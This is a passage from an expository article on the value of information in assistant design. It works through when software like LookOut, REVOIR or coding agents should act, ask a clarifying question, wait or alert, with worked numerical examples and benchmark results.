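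The value of information is how much an answer is expected to improve the later decision, before subtracting the cost of asking. Below p*, LookOut would otherwise do nothing, so the answer helps only if the user has the goal, and its expected value is *p* × B. Above p*, LookOut would otherwise act, so the answer helps only if the user lacks the goal, and its expected value is (1 − *p*) × C. A correct answer is therefore worth the smaller of these two amounts. For the vague message, that is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, three times the cost of asking. For Bob's message, it is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, slightly less than the cost.

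The two amounts are equal at p*, where the value of an answer peaks at

B × C / (B + C),

or 0.343 in the running example. The best moment for a question is therefore when acting and doing nothing look equally good, which need not be when the goal is as likely as not. If C were nine times B, a question would be most useful at a goal probability of 90%.

The peak also sets a limit on how annoying a question can be. If *c* is above 0.343, asking is not the best option at any probability. This can happen even when both of Horvitz's expectations about the utilities hold. When *c* is 0.4, asking has a utility of 0.6 if the user has the goal and 0.4 if not, so it still beats doing nothing in the first case and acting in the second. But at p*, asking has an expected utility of 0.514, compared with 0.571 for either alternative.

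In that case the formulas put the "lower" threshold at 0.667 and the "upper" one at 0.5. A program that acted on everything above its upper threshold would open the calendar at 0.55, when doing nothing is slightly better. Software that computes its own thresholds should check that the lower one is below the upper one, and go back to p* if it is not.

If asking a question has no utility penalty, the thresholds move to 0 and 1, and asking is never worse than acting or doing nothing. The off-switch game, a model of whether a machine should let a person shut it down, relies on a similar fact.

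Using a single *c* for everybody is a simplification. The question may hardly bother someone who was about to schedule a lunch but greatly bother someone busy with another matter. If it lowers the first user's utility by 0.05 and the second's by 0.2, asking is the best choice when *p* is between 0.267 and 0.923. Both thresholds rise because, when *p* is low, most users are the kind who mind the question more. Horvitz's separate utilities for the two kinds of user can express this difference directly.

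### Withholding, testing and treating

Doctors face a similar choice when they can leave a patient untreated, order a test or start treatment. Pauker and Kassirer derived two threshold probabilities of disease for this choice in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), 19 years before Horvitz's paper. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the "testing" threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold. Between the two, the doctor should order the test and base treatment on the result.

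The disease corresponds to the user's goal, treatment to acting and the test to a question. But medical tests are often wrong, so Pauker and Kassirer took account of their reliability as well as their risks. The usual measures are sensitivity, the share of ill people who test positive, and specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, restate the two thresholds in these terms. With the symbols used here, they are

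lower threshold = ((1 − specificity) × C + *c*) / ((1 − specificity) × C + sensitivity × B)

upper threshold = (specificity × C − *c*) / (specificity × C + (1 − sensitivity) × B).

If the test is never wrong, both measures are 1 and the formulas reduce to *c* / B and 1 − *c* / C.

Böttcher and Felder trace part of the idea, the value of an imperfect yes-or-no signal, to Peirce, who in 1884 calculated the average profit from tornado forecasts. A correct forecast earned money and a false one lost it. Peirce considered only places where people would otherwise take no precautions, which corresponds to the part of the graph below p*.

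An accurate test can be worthwhile over a very wide range of probabilities. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023), a review, describes a study in which clinicians read invented cases of patients with HIV and said whether they would test, treat or do neither. For a stable outpatient with possible tuberculosis of the lungs, their answers implied a threshold of 74.5% for treating when no test is available. Given the accuracy of a rapid molecular test, testing was then the best choice for any probability between 6.2% and 96%. For an unstable outpatient, who has more to lose from a delay in treatment, the range was 0.92% to 77%.

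Those calculations ignore the test's cost and any harm it does. De Rooij and colleagues point out that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing even inside the range, especially just above its lower end. The same is true of questions in an interface. A designer who considers only how accurate the answer is will conclude that the software should ask about almost everything.

The review also found a large gap between the thresholds doctors state and those that expected utility implies. Most doctors gave a probability threshold for treating tuberculosis of between 20% and 50%, but calculations from the harms of the disease and of the treatment put it at around 2% or 3%. One possible reason is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they allow by not treating. The doctors may be treating too few people, or the calculation may leave out something they are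 right to care about. LookOut's users may be no better than doctors at choosing utilities and thresholds that agree.

### When LookOut mishears the answer

Users can normally tell whether they want an appointment, so asking them should be more reliable than most medical tests. The system can still get the wrong answer. LookOut's animated character took spoken answers, and speech recognition makes mistakes. People also dismiss dialog boxes without reading them.

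Horvitz gives no error rates, so suppose that LookOut misinterprets one answer in ten, whether the user means "yes" or "no". A user who has the goal then gets the calendar nine times out of ten, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.84. For a user who lacks the goal, the expected utility is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.62. The range in which LookOut should ask shrinks at both ends, from 0.167–0.875 to 0.290–0.795. LookOut should now do nothing when a message scores 0.2 and open the calendar without asking when one scores 0.85, whereas before it should have asked in both cases.

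Even if asking doesn't reduce utility, asking and then obeying the answer is best only for probabilities between 0.129 and 0.923 at the same error rate, because LookOut can mishear the answer. Suppose LookOut asks about 1,000 messages that each score 0.95. Of the 950 users who want the calendar, LookOut mishears 95 as refusing. Of the 50 who don't want it, LookOut correctly hears 45 refuse. So 95 of the 140 apparent refusals, or 68%, come from users who want the calendar. That is still above p*, so LookOut would do better to open the calendar even when it hears "no".

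A program that asks a question and then overrides the answer would rightly infuriate people, so LookOut should not ask when no answer could change what it ought to do. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software that offers help unprompted, states more generally that the information in an answer has no positive value if it doesn't change the system's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions. The survey adds that the question may still have another effect, such as showing politeness.

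The value of an imperfect answer also peaks at p*. Böttcher and Felder's formula implies that the peak is the value of a perfect answer multiplied by

sensitivity + specificity − 1.

If 90% of answers are correct, the multiplier is 0.8 and the peak falls from 0.343 to 0.274. If only half were correct, the multiplier would be 0 and the question would be worthless. If asking reduces utility by 0.1, LookOut should never ask unless at least 65% of answers are correct.

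The kind of error matters too. The last two rows of the table show what happens if 30% of the users who want the service dismiss the question by reflex, or if 30% of those who don't want it accept by reflex.

| Answers | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0.167 | 0.875 | 0.343 |
| 10% wrong either way | 0.290 | 0.795 | 0.274 |
| 30% of "yes" answers become "no" | 0.238 | 0.714 | 0.240 |
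| 30% of "no" answers become "yes" | 0.405 | 0.821 | 0.240 |

Careless refusals mainly lower the upper threshold. If many people who want the calendar dismiss the question, LookOut should open the calendar without asking more often. Careless acceptances mainly raise the lower threshold, because asking people who probably don't want the service then opens many unwanted windows.

This affects which button a dialog box should select by default. Suppose the same share of people press return without reading, whatever the default. The default should then be "no" below p* and "yes" above it. Either way, a careless user gets what LookOut would have done without asking, so the question does no harm beyond the interruption. With a 30% error rate and a message that scores 0.3, an answer is worth 0.126 if the errors all go towards "no", but only 0.012 if they all go towards "yes".

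### The highest of several lines

Interfaces often have more options than these three. LookOut might show a small button beside the message, like the one in Gmail, or open the calendar in a corner of the screen. Tang and colleagues prove a general result for any finite number of options, provided that each option's expected utility is a straight line in *p*. The best available utility then follows the upper envelope of the lines, meaning the highest of them at each probability. The best option can change only where two lines cross on this envelope.

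Each line has a starting height, its utility when *p* is 0, and a slope, which is how much the utility rises as *p* goes from 0 to 1. Options *i* and *j* cross at

*p* = (starting height of *i* − starting height of *j*) / (slope of *j* − slope of *i*).

In the running example, doing nothing starts at 0.8 with a slope of −0.4, asking starts at 0.7 with a slope of 0.2, and acting starts at 0 with a slope of 1. The three lines cross in pairs at 0.167, 0.571 and 0.875. The middle crossing, which is the old action threshold, no longer matters because asking has an expected utility of 0.814 there, compared with 0.571 for the other two.

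The small button adds another option, with a utility of 0.78 for a user who lacks the goal and barely notices it. The utility is 0.85 for a user who has the goal, since some people will overlook the button, so its line has a slope of 0.07. LookOut should then do nothing up to a probability of 0.043, show the button up to 0.615, ask aloud up to 0.875, and act above that. For the vague message, the button has a slightly higher expected utility than the question, 0.815 compared with 0.80.

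If a clearer design raised the button's utility to 0.92 for people who have the goal, the button would be better than the question for both kinds of user. The question would no longer be on the envelope, and LookOut should never ask it. An option can also drop out when no single alternative is better for both kinds of user, as the question that lowered utility by 0.4 did.

As *p* rises, the best option can change only to one with a steeper line, because two straight lines can cross only once. The slopes alone determine the order of the options, and they depend on the particular question, suggestion or action. Tang and colleagues warn against assuming that the options naturally fall in order of increasing autonomy, from silence through questions and suggestions to action.

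The result also assumes that only *p* varies. Tang and colleagues point out that software can be equally sure of a user's need in two situations but have good reason to step in only in one, because the help it can offer in the other is poor or risky. Two changes to LookOut show how a fixed threshold goes wrong.

Suppose first that LookOut could also take a riskier action, sending Bob a reply that accepts the invitation. An unwanted reply is a loss of 4 to the user, compared with 0.8 for opening the calendar when it isn't wanted. If the other numbers stay the same, the upper threshold rises from 0.875 for the calendar to 0.975 for the reply. At a goal probability of 0.9, LookOut should therefore open the calendar without asking but ask before it sends a reply. The threshold for asking stays at 0.167 because the larger loss can occur only when LookOut acts on its own.

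For the second change, suppose the message is so muddled that LookOut will probably fill in the wrong date, which cuts the benefit of help from 0.6 to 0.15. The lower threshold then rises from 0.167 to 0.667. The probability that the user wants an appointment is still 0.5, but a question that was well worth asking would now waste the user's time.

A fixed pair of thresholds is reasonable for a single service with fairly constant stakes, such as opening a calendar. It is much less reasonable for an assistant that drafts messages, books tickets and spends money, because the stakes differ between these actions. Such an assistant can still use the same rule, but it needs to compute the thresholds for each action or compare the expected utilities directly.

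### Fleming and Cohen's rule for asking

LookOut's question is about what the user wants, which the user nearly always knows. Software may also need a fact that the user doesn't know. *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users* (Jung, 2010) gives the example of a program that must route a fire brigade through a city after an earthquake. The direct route crosses a bridge that may have collapsed, and the other route is longer but avoids it. The program could ask whether the bridge is passable, but asking helps only if the person it asks can find out.

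The computer scientists Fleming and Cohen developed a rule for such cases. Their system considers whether the user has the knowledge it needs, is willing to share it and can understand the question. Jung's thesis, which Cohen supervised, sets out the calculation. The system should ask if

expected utility with the question − expected utility without it > cost of asking.

Without the question, the system takes the action that looks best on what it already knows. With it, the system considers each possible answer in turn, finds the best action given that answer, and averages the resulting utilities, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then allows for the chance that no useful answer comes, in which case it falls back on its original choice:

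expected utility with the question = P(answer) × (expected utility given an answer) + (1 − P(answer)) × (expected utility without the question).

For LookOut's vague message, the best choice without asking is to do nothing, which has an expected utility of 0.6. With a correct answer, the expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the user always answers, the gain is 0.3. If the user answers only three times in ten, the gain falls to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is less than the 0.1 utility lost by asking, so LookOut should not ask. When the user is certain to answer correctly, the rule gives the same two thresholds as before.

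The rule therefore extends the simple model. It works for any number of possible answers and actions, though open-ended questions need additional methods. The decision also depends on the person, so the same system, facing the same uncertainty, may ask an expert but not a beginner. Fleming and Cohen also proposed a qualitative version for applications with little data.

It is hard to estimate what a new user knows. In *The use of increasingly specific user models*, Fleming starts from what the system expects of users in general and of the user's type, such as experts or beginners. The system records how often it has asked each user a question and how often that user has answered. As this record grows, the system gives it more weight, until it outweighs the initial expectations. The system treats questions in a similar way, combining evidence about the specific question, its topic and the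 whole subject.

Fleming and Cohen calculate the cost of asking as a weighted sum of separate costs, where the simple model uses a constant *c*. The main ones are the time the exchange takes and the bother to the user. Bother depends on how willing the user is to be asked, on a scale from 0 to 10, and on a running total of earlier interruptions, in which hard questions count for more and older ones gradually count for less.

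In the version Jung describes, the bother cost is

(10 − *w*) + (1 − α^*b*) / (1 − α), where α = 1.26 − 0.05 × *w*.

Here *w* is the user's willingness and *b* is the running total. Doubling the total from 5 to 10 raises the cost from 3.1 to 3.9 for the most willing user, and from 18.4 to 44.9 for the least willing. The curves assume that the most willing user gets used to questions while the least willing finds each one worse than the last. Fleming chose the constants to produce these shapes, which are plausible but not based on measurements of how much real users mind being asked.

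## Many possible goals and the value of a question

For each message, LookOut only had to determine whether the user wanted the calendar. A request in ordinary language can have many meanings, and some wrong guesses do far more harm than others, so a single goal probability isn't enough. Newer assistants give each plausible meaning its own probability and work out how much the user's answer to a question would improve their choice of action.

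### Two Annas and a reminder

Suppose the user tells an assistant, "Invite Bob and Anna to lunch on Thursday, and remind me beforehand." The address book has two Annas, and the assistant can't tell which one the user means or whether the reminder should come 5, 10, 15 or 30 minutes before lunch. That makes eight possible meanings, which we can take to be equally likely.

If the assistant gets everything right, the utility is 1. Inviting the wrong Anna lowers it by 0.8, because the user has to withdraw the invitation and explain. A wrong reminder lowers it by only 0.04, because the user can change it in a couple of clicks. As before, asking a question lowers the utility by 0.1, and doing nothing has a utility of 0.4.

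An assistant that acts at once picks the wrong Anna half the time and the wrong reminder three times in four. Its expected utility is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.57.

The assistant can use Fleming and Cohen's rule to value a question, averaging the best expected utility after each possible answer and subtracting the utility lost by asking. Here each answer changes the probabilities of the eight meanings, and we can assume the user always replies.

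| | Uncertainty removed | Expected utility before cost | After cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0 bits | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Ask about the reminder | 2 bits | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ask which Anna | 1 bit | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Ask both | 3 bits | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Each bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities. The reminder question provides two bits by cutting eight meanings to two, and the Anna question provides one by cutting them to four. An assistant that chose questions by information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty, would ask about the reminder. But that question improves the outcome by 0.03, while the Anna question improves it by 0.40. Because asking about the reminder also lowers utility by 0.1, the assistant would do better to guess without asking it.

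Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have language models choose questions by this improvement in the outcome. At each turn, the model asks the question whose improvement most exceeds its cost, or acts if no question is worth its cost.

Asking until the assistant is confident enough fails for the same reason as choosing questions by information gain. Once the user has said which Anna they mean, four meanings remain, each with a probability of 25%. A rule that required 90% confidence would still ask about the reminder, which would lower the expected utility from 0.87 to 0.80.

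Dong and colleagues compared their rule with confidence thresholds and with asking a fixed number of questions. The tasks included guessing an animal, worth 1 point if correct, and diagnosing an illness, worth 10. Their rule, which needed no tuning, did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. To keep the calculation manageable, they allowed only questions with a fixed list of possible answers.

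Current models are not very good at telling useful questions from useless ones. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) wrote 43 planning tasks in which a person knows facts that are missing from the records. In one, the model plans rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan, and vehicle 2 by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change it. The team used optimisation software to check which facts changed the plan. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of those facts and 32–41% of the similar-sounding ones that made no difference.

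Another of their tasks shows that even a fact with a large effect on the outcome may not be worth asking about. A sweet maker's best possible profit is $2,800 at today's price for glucose syrup and $3,250 at the price in the records. But the most profitable recipe is the same at either price, so a planner loses nothing by not knowing today's price.

### How REVOIR chooses between asking and acting

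An assistant that answers open-ended requests has no ready-made list of meanings or table of utilities. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that needs no training and gets all its estimates from a language model. For example, a user might ask, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film or one of several remakes.

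1. The model proposes five hypotheses about what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores into weights that add up to 1.
2. To value acting, the model drafts an answer and scores how well it would serve a user with each of the five intentions. REVOIR takes the weighted average of these scores and subtracts the cost to the user of reading the answer.
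3. To value asking, the model proposes five questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user with each intention, revises the hypotheses and weights, drafts a new answer and scores that. REVOIR averages the results and subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the reply.
4. REVOIR asks the best question if its value is higher than the value of acting. After the real reply, it starts again from the first step. Otherwise it gives its answer.

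The third step looks only one question ahead, since it assumes that REVOIR will act as soon as it has the reply. The calculation therefore leaves out the value of a question that helps only by leading to a better second question.

Information gain is a special case of this method. Suppose REVOIR's score were the logarithm of the probability it gives to each meaning, instead of the quality of its answer. The expected score would then be the negative of the entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If asking carried no penalty and users never corrected the assistant, the difference in expected score between asking and acting would equal the information gain. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built this version, which they called REIGN. Comparing REIGN with REVOIR tests whether aiming for better answers works better than aiming for less uncertainty.

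### Corrections in place of questions

Often the user can see the result of the assistant's guess and correct it, an option the discussion so far has left out. A correction gives the assistant the same information as the answer to a question would, but the user has to make the effort only when the guess is wrong.

Suppose the assistant shows the invitation to the user before sending it, and pointing out the wrong Anna costs the user 0.1, as much as answering a question. Asking first still has an expected utility of 0.87. If the assistant guesses instead, the user has to correct it half the time, so the expected cost is 0.05 and the expected utility is 0.92. In general, guessing first is better when

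chance of a wrong guess × cost of a correction < cost of a question.

This assumes that the user notices every mistake. If the user misses one and the wrong Anna gets the invitation, the loss is 0.8. With these numbers, guessing first is better only if users catch at least 86% of wrong guesses. If the assistant sends the invitation without showing it to the user, it should ask first, because any correction would come too late.

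To account for corrections, REVOIR adds a term to the value of acting: the expected reward after a correction minus the penalty for making one, all multiplied by the probability that the user will need to make a correction. It estimates this probability as 1 minus the weight of the leading hypothesis, so the probability is higher when the user's meaning is less certain.

Real corrections may give less information than this calculation assumes. "Wrong Anna" is enough to identify the right one if there are two Annas, but if there are ten, it leaves nine candidates. Tang, Fan and colleagues had 19 people play the person who knew the missing facts, over 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact needed to correct it. A language model in the same role left the fact out only 7% of the time.

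### Ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions with a reference answer for each meaning. A language model played the user, who had one meaning in mind, and another model scored the assistant's final answer from 0 to 1. One version of the test ended the conversation after the assistant's first answer, and the other let the user correct it.

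The alternatives included answering directly and ReAct, a common prompting method in which the model reasons in words between actions and decides whether to ask. In a third, the model asked questions until its uncertainty fell below a set level. The team also fine-tuned a model to ask clarifying questions. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with REVOIR and REIGN at the settings that allow the longest messages.

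| Method | Questions | Score | Questions and corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3.3 | 0.451 | 5.0 | 0.493 |
| Ask until sure enough | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| REIGN (information gain) | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |

REVOIR got slightly better answers than REIGN with far fewer questions, which is consistent with the example of the two Annas. When the user could make corrections, REVOIR cut its questions from 5.6 to 2.6 and relied on 1.3 corrections. The other methods did not adjust in this way, and their combined number of questions and corrections rose. At the strictest limit on message length, where REVOIR already asked few questions, its total also rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

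The differences in score are small, and even a model that was shown the right answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.619. ReAct did slightly better than REVOIR when the user could make corrections. Without corrections, a vote among 20 ReAct attempts scored 0.564, higher than REVOIR at any setting, but used more than three times as much text. With two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR beat both kinds of ReAct in both versions of the test.

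For the small model, whether REVOIR is the best method depends on how much a question bothers the user. The team subtracted a fixed penalty from the score for each question or correction and compared every method at its best setting. REVOIR scored highest once the penalty exceeded 0.008 without corrections, or 0.002 with them. A user who would give up 0.01 points to avoid a question should therefore prefer REVOIR.

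REVOIR's own penalties for messages in this test were less realistic because they depended only on length. A message carried no penalty up to a set number of words. In the main comparison, a question of up to 100 words carried none if the user could answer it in 50 words or fewer. This measure leaves out the fact that even a short question can break someone's concentration.

More reasoning effort did not make models better at deciding when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The researchers think the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer to their first interpretation of the question.

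When Gemini answered directly with more than minimal reasoning, it beat every method that asks questions, by covering several meanings at once. For a question about Santa, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and the television versions. The scoring favoured such answers because it didn't penalise length. But a short list may well be the best response when reading it takes less effort than answering a question. The assistant can't do the same with an invitation, because it would have to invite both Annas.

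Since all the users were simulated, the team asked a small group of people to read some of the conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, so real users might correct the assistant less often. In another test, the simulated user declined to answer a fifth of the requests for clarification, with replies such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR still had the highest score when the first answer was final.

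### Household tasks

In the second experiment, an assistant had to do cooking tasks in a simulated home, such as making an omelette for breakfast. The assistant didn't know the simulated user's preferences, like non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The measure of success was the share of these preferences that the result satisfied. All the methods used Llama 3.1 70B.

| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions |
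|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned model | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.2–22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned model, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It needed examples of other users' preferences in its instructions to reach these figures. Those examples included the preferences of the "familiar" users, so the 56% for new users is the better guide. Without examples, REVOIR did about as well as a model that asked 22 questions.

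Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the other methods' results from the benchmark's original paper instead of rerunning the methods. They also had REVOIR ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask as they went. That difference in timing probably put REVOIR at a disadvantage.

The penalty for each question in this experiment was only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. REVOIR stopped after about two questions because it estimated that a third would add almost nothing. Always asking used 20 more questions and produced no better result than REVOIR without examples, so that estimate seems to have been roughly right.

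REVOIR's results depended heavily on how it represented uncertainty. The version shown in the table kept a separate probability for each preference, such as 70% for non-dairy milk. Another version weighted complete sets of preferences, as one would weight the eight meanings of the lunch request. Without examples, that version satisfied only 33–36% of the preferences, no more than ReAct. A handful of complete sets may leave out the right combination, and no decision rule can make up for that.

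### Training a model when to ask

REVOIR has to simulate several conversations before each reply. The alternative is to train a model in advance to ask at the right time. The model's choice of when to ask then depends on what the training rewards.

Mo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a search assistant on conversations that people had labelled with the right kind of response, such as answering, asking for clarification or declining to answer. One part of the reward is 1 for the right kind and −0.5 for any other. If a response has a probability *q* of being the right kind, its expected reward is

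*q* × 1 − (1 − *q*) × 0.5 = 1.5 × *q* − 0.5,

which is highest for whichever kind is most likely to be right. With only two kinds to choose from, the threshold is 50%. Mo and colleagues intended the penalty to discourage needless questions and refusals. But a needless question loses exactly as much as a rash answer, so making the penalty larger would not change which response is best. The rest of the reward depends on how well the search results and the final answer match a reference text, and it also takes no account of how much harm a mistake would do.

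Tests can have a similar bias. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) score assistants on whether they ask for crucial missing information. They don't account for the burden a question places on the user, though they accept that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer. A developer who trained a model to do well on that score would be ignoring that burden.

The fine-tuned model in the household experiment learned from a teacher that knew the user's preferences. At each step, the model compared its own action with the teacher's and worked out what it could have asked to arrive at the better one. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted this method to ambiguous questions, their model did worse than one that never asked. They suspect this was because the training rewarded questions that made the exact wording of the reference answer more likely, and those may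 not be the questions that lead to good answers.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, chose a reward closer to the value of information. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The reward was the share of the removed details that the model's final description included.

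When the model could ask as many questions as there were missing details, training raised the share of those details it recovered from 28% to 78%. The trained model did no better than the original when neither could ask questions, so it had learned to ask and not merely to guess. The reward counted every detail equally, as if the reminder mattered as much as Anna. This made little difference here, because the models ranked in the same order when the details were weighted by importance.

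They then tested the model with 76 people, which is rare in a field that relies on simulated users. Each participant looked at a photograph, described it, and answered questions for as long as they liked before the system generated an image. With the trained model, the images were closer to the original photographs, even though participants answered an average of 2.81 questions, compared with 4.90 for the untrained model. The questions and answers were longer, so participants read and wrote more in total (267 words compared with 195), but they finished in 440 seconds instead of 534.

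The participants decided when to stop, so the study tested what the model asked but not when it asked. With simulated users, the trained model could also choose when to stop, but it stopped too early and recovered fewer details than when it had to ask every question it was allowed.

### Questions from coding agents

Programming is well suited to studying clarification because tests can show whether the finished software works. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. A coding agent questions a simulated client until it is ready, then must build the software without further help. The best of nine recent models, GPT-6 Astra, passed all the tests on 67% of the tasks. Models that understood the client's requirements better also delivered working software more often, with a correlation of 0.89,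 though stronger models may simply be better at both.

Asking more questions does not necessarily help. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) gave a coding agent software bug reports with information removed, and trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions for it. The ideal reward was whether the agent fixed the bug, but measuring that would have meant running the whole agent for every set of questions tried in training. They used four substitutes: whether the questions avoided repeating the report, were specific to the bug, could be answered by the user, and concerned the kind of information that usually helps. A question about the error message scored about five times as high on the last measure as one about outside documentation.

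| Who asks | Bugs fixed | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

Out of the 250 bugs in the test, the numbers fixed by CLARITI and GPT-5 differ by only three, so the gain is in the number of questions asked. Without the reward for questions that the user could answer, the share of bugs fixed fell to 24.4%, hardly better than with no questions. People who report a bug can usually supply an error message or a screenshot, but few could describe the order in which the program's internal components run. Fleming and Cohen's rule allows for this by including the chance that the user knows the answer.

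*CONTRA* (2026) applies the value of information more directly by having coding agents ask only questions whose answers would change what the program does. With a limit of five questions, it was better than three other methods at balancing the need to ask necessary questions against the need to avoid unnecessary ones. Two of these methods let the model decide whether to ask, and they often missed necessary questions. The third asked whenever several draft programs behaved differently, which led to many unnecessary questions.

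## Timing, delay and repeated questions

A question worth asking can still come at a bad moment. If LookOut asks about lunch while the user is on the second line of a long message, it interrupts their reading, and they may not know the answer yet. If it asks a minute later, they may already have opened the calendar by hand.

### LookOut's timing model

To work out how long LookOut should wait before acting, Horvitz used its logs of each message's length and the time between the user opening the message and calling the scheduling service by hand. In data from several users, the delay increased with message length along an S-shaped curve. It changed little among short messages, rose steeply over the middle lengths and then levelled off, presumably because people skim long messages. The graph for one user covers messages of up to 2,500 bytes (roughly 400 words) and delays of up to ten seconds.

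LookOut came with a default curve based on these studies. It could also learn a personal curve by fitting a piecewise linear regression to the user's logged delays. Users who wanted neither could set a fixed delay. Horvitz suspected that complicated or ambiguous dates also lengthened the delay and was still studying this in 1999.

The log records when users opened the calendar, which may be later than when they would have welcomed help. If a user was ready after four seconds but took another three to find the button, the log records a seven-second delay.

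LookOut's timing model was separate from its choice between acting, asking and doing nothing, and only postponed the help. Horvitz mentions the alternative of making the utilities themselves depend on time, so that delay becomes another option to compare with the others. For the vague message "We must have lunch some time", with a goal probability of 0.5, asking at once has an expected utility of 0.80. If asking after the user has finished reading lowers utility by only 0.03 instead of 0.1, but the wait lowers it by another 0.02 for a user who wants the calendar, asking later has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.77 = 0.86. LookOut should then wait a few seconds before asking.

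LookOut withdrew its question if the user didn't answer. How long it waited depended on the goal probability, and it waited longer if it detected the user saying "hmm" or "uh". After withdrawing the question, it did nothing more unless the user clicked its icon.

Horvitz doesn't give the formula for the wait, but a simple model shows why it should depend on *p*. Suppose the question lowers the user's utility by 0.01 for every second it stays on the screen. A user who wants the calendar has a 10% chance of answering in any second, and one who doesn't want it never answers. LookOut should wait another second as long as *p* × 0.1 × 0.6 is more than 0.01, or *p* is above 0.167. Each silent second lowers *p*, because a user who wanted the calendar would probably have answered by now. LookOut should give up after about 8 seconds if *p* starts at 0.3, 16 seconds if it starts at 0.5, and 29 seconds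 if it starts at 0.8.

### Interrupting now or delivering late

Notifications involve the same trade-off. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked out when a computer should tell its user about a new email. The user will see the email eventually, so the benefit of an alert is only that the user sees it sooner. If the loss from delay builds up at a steady rate, then

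net value of an alert = loss per minute × minutes until the user would otherwise look − expected cost of interrupting.

The software usually can't determine exactly how urgent a message is or how busy the user is, so it averages over the possibilities. Suppose an email has a 25% chance of being urgent. Each minute of delay costs the user 9 cents if the email is urgent and 1 cent if it isn't, which averages to 3 cents a minute. If the user would normally check the inbox in 20 minutes, an alert now saves 60 cents on average.

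Suppose an interruption costs the user $1 during concentrated work and 10 cents during idle browsing. If the software estimates a 70% chance that the user is concentrating, the expected cost of interrupting is 73 cents. An alert worth 60 cents to the user would then have a net value of −13 cents, so the software should hold it back.

Five minutes later the user starts browsing, and the chance that they are concentrating drops to 10%. Interrupting now costs 19 cents on average. An alert saves the remaining 15 minutes of delay, worth 45 cents. Its net value is therefore 26 cents, so the software should show the alert. The loss from the first five minutes doesn't enter the calculation because no alert can recover it.

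Grouping messages can also justify an interruption that none of them would justify alone. Three such emails arriving together would be worth $1.80 to a busy user, so a combined alert would be worthwhile even if it cost 90 cents. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the values overstates the benefit when the messages concern the same matter.

The Priorities prototype estimated the urgency of each email with the same type of classifier that LookOut used. One of the researchers rated 200 emails for urgency by hand, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with the prototype's estimates. This is good evidence that software can judge urgency, at least for one person's mail, but the comparison didn't test whether the prototype's alerts came at good moments.

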